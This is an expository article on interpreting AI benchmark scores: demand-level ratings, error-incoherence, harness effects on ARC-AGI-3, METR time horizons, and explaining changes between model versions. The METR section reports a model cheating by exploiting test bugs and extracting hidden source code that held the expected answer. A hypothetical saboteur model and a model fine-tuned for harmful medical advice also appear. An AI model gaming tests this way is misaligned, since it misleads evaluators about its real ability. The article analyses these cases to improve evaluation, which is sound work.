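The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance of a correct answer falls as questions get harder. The mixed-effects model fixes a at 1. If a is 2, a model with an ability of 1.5 has an 88% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0.5, 50% at a difficulty of 1.5 and 12% at 2.5. If a is 0.5, the three chances are 62%, 50% and 38%.

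This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't explain much. Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from how often models fail it, so "the model failed because the question was hard" partly restates the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) add in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the estimates depend on which models and benchmarks are analysed. Most versions of the theory also can't predict the result on a new question, because its difficulty is unknown until some models have tried it.

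### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues instead rate each question before any model answers it. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or more". The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, how unusual a question is, and how long it takes. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of questions.

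To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used for that estimate. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower its average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding or removing other models wouldn't change its ability either.

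These profiles can explain scores that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the OlymMATH Hard questions have demands of around 4 or 5. Saying simply that the model can or can't do mathematics would therefore be a poor summary.

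The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. In the revised version in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) require a benchmark to cover a wide range of demands on the ability it is meant to test and make low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions vary mostly in how much attention and searching they require.

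For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether each of the model's answers would be correct. The inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how easily one could guess the answer. AUROC here measures how well the predictions rank the model's successes above its failures.

| Questions to predict | AUROC from ratings | AUROC from a fine-tuned language model | Calibration error from ratings |
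|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | Fell much further | 4 points |

The calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. Unlike the language model, the forest uses inputs that a person can read, and according to the preprint, six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set. But the forest itself is much harder to follow than the logistic formula.

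Some of this accuracy may come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o scores 99% on date arithmetic and 27% on a chemistry benchmark, so a predictor given only the source of each question would do much better than chance on a mixture of the two. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with predicting the model's overall average for every question, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Comparing predictions within each benchmark would be a more demanding test.

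The researchers also describe their method as causal. They argue that lowering the Qwen model's quantitative ability from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, while lowering it to 1 would affect it greatly. This is a clear prediction, but nobody has lowered the ability and rerun the test. The evidence so far is associational, the first of Pearl's levels. Many of the demands also rise and fall together in existing benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to predict the risk of a bad answer before a model responds, which requires only association.

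### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A score can also be divided into parts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by repeating the same mistake or by behaving unpredictably. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias², which measures consistent error, and variance, which measures unpredictability.

Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, across all the questions. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if none is.

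One version of the calculation uses squared distances. For a question with four options, we write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and take the mean of these lists over many runs. The squared distance from the mean to the right answer is the bias², and the average squared distance from each answer to the mean is the variance. In the table, A is the right answer.

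| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure replaces squared distances with a divergence between probability distributions. The researchers report similar patterns with either version.

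The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, but the pattern held across runs of the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, though their errors were considerably more incoherent.

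The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the results were very noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

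Under this division, averaging several independent answers should reduce the variance but not the bias. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias didn't change. In the second row of the table, averaging eight answers would lower the variance from 0.5 to about 0.06 and leave the bias² at 0.5.

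Error-incoherence is harder to interpret as a measure of how a model goes wrong, because it partly depends on how often the model is right. In the first three rows of the table, where the model uses only A and B, error-incoherence equals accuracy. A model that improves from always wrong to usually right therefore becomes more "incoherent". This could contribute to the trend on the hardest questions, but it doesn't explain the difference between long and short runs of the same question, because those runs had similar accuracy.

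Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure gives limited support for this. Suppose someone trains a model to sabotage one run in 20 by choosing B, and it answers correctly in the rest. Its errors are 95% incoherent by this measure, although they all serve the same purpose. A consistent error might also reflect only a common misconception, rather than a wrong goal.

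The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure bias for open-ended goals, because measuring it requires a known right answer, and that they did not investigate what causes the incoherence. They believe the training goals for their tasks were mostly sound. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable.

### Keep the model, change the harness

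Researchers can change a model's score without changing its weights. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

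| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. The Adapter adds 36 points at max effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. Across effort settings, scores vary by 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Adapter. ARC Prize gives no margins of error for these scores, so it is unclear whether low effort is really worse than none.

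Both harnesses run the same model, so the gap between their scores can't come from a difference in model ability. Nor can the score be split into 62.7 points from the model and 37 from the harness, because the harness can't play a game by itself and its contribution depends on what the model does with the retained reasoning. This is another case where the contributions aren't additive, so the score describes the model and harness together. The comparison also can't show which feature matters more, since the Adapter adds both at once. Testing each one separately would take two more harnesses.

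Comparing models requires keeping the harness fixed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retained reasoning and compression greatly improved Sol's results too.

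ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Neither result is the model's "real" score, but the Adapter result is more relevant to someone choosing a model for a product that includes those features. ARC Prize now plans to publish both, clearly labelled.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

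METR, an organisation that tests AI models, summarises performance on software tasks by how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. This is an item response model in which the logarithm of human time serves as the difficulty. ADeLe includes nearly the same quantity as one of its 18 scales, where it counts as a source of difficulty separate from the abilities a question tests.

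Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a slope of roughly 0.6. The formula predicts a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 70 minutes. A model with the same 12-hour horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours, so the 50% horizon alone is a poor measure of reliability. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, a misreading that METR (2026) warned against in January.

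METR fits h and β separately for each model, typically from eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure also penalised steep slopes by mistake, which raised the horizons of strong models. Suppose the data show that a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks, but few longer tasks are available. The fitted curve reaches 50% at 13.4 hours if the slope is 0.7 and at 16.4 hours if it is 0.6, so the horizon changes by three hours even though the model's behaviour is the same. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

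The corrected curve still predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better. METR also compared other ways of fitting the data and found that a simpler model, with the same slope for every AI model, best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

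| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |

Most of these results fall within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Task lengths are a particular weakness, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

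### When cheating decides the result

METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
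| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating can matter a great deal. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task eight times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating five times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if we leave those attempts out and 88% if cheating counts as success. A few such tasks near the end of the curve can change the horizon substantially.

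The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task properly in this setting, but a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out cheating attempts would estimate honest ability if they were a random selection, but the model may cheat more when a task is hard. Leaving them out also removed all of Sol's data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a passing score by any means, and gives an estimate far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

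METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. More attempts under the same conditions wouldn't settle which rule to use. Fixing the exploitable bugs and running the tasks again would help more. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat, so another useful test would be to change the wording and see whether honest successes replace the cheating. METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to reach its overall judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

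### Sudden gains and random seeds

Researchers sometimes report that an ability is almost absent in small models and appears abruptly at a certain size. The way they score the answers may explain this. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, raising the accuracy per token from 70% to 90% to 98% raises the score from 3% to 35% to 82%. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden gains come from scoring rules like this one.

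Luck in training can also explain a score. According to Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interpret emergence as a shift in how performance is distributed across models trained from different random starting weights. The chance of learning an ability may rise with model size, even if there is no size at which every model suddenly learns it.

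Suppose a training run either learns a task and scores 90%, or fails to learn it and scores 10%. Across five model sizes, the chance of learning rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the average score rises smoothly from 18% to 82%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 10% and 90%. In 57% of such experiments, the scores show a single clean jump from 10% to 90%, at a model size that varies between experiments.

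To tell whether a jump in scores reflects a real threshold or differences between seeds, researchers need to train several models of each size with different seeds. If size alone determines the result, models of the same size should have similar scores. If seeds matter as they do in the example, some small models will succeed and some large ones will fail. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once because of the cost, so an abrupt gain between two such models is weak evidence of a threshold. Averaging over seeds wouldn't remove a jump caused by the scoring rule, so researchers have to check the scoring rule too.

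### Explaining the change between two versions

A developer who updates a model often wants to know why its score changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that researchers should explain this change directly, instead of explaining either version alone. For a measured behaviour B, the change is

ΔB = B(new version) − B(old version),

and they call it a behavioural shift if its size exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent help in 90% of emergencies before an update and 20% afterwards. An analysis of the new version might find that the word "mild" strongly influences its advice. But if "mild" had the same influence in the old version, it doesn't explain the drop. The explanation has to identify something that differs between the versions and accounts for the 70 points.

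They list ten properties that such an explanation, or the method behind it, should have. Researchers should examine both versions with the same prompts and methods, check that the result holds after rewording, and test it by intervention. They should also use placebo comparisons, a kind of null model, to rule out differences that any further training would cause.

In a small demonstration in the paper, the researchers compared a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. On 15 prompts, the two models' activations differed most in the third-to-last layer. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer with the original's made its answers more like the original's.

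This supports the idea that the change passes through that layer, but it doesn't show that the change happened there. The replacement discards everything the new version computed in the earlier layers, so only the last two layers can still act differently. The answers would probably move towards the old ones even if fine-tuning had altered only the first few layers. Patching other layers in turn would show where the effect begins. Replacing the activations with those of a model fine-tuned on harmless medical text would provide the placebo that the researchers recommend.
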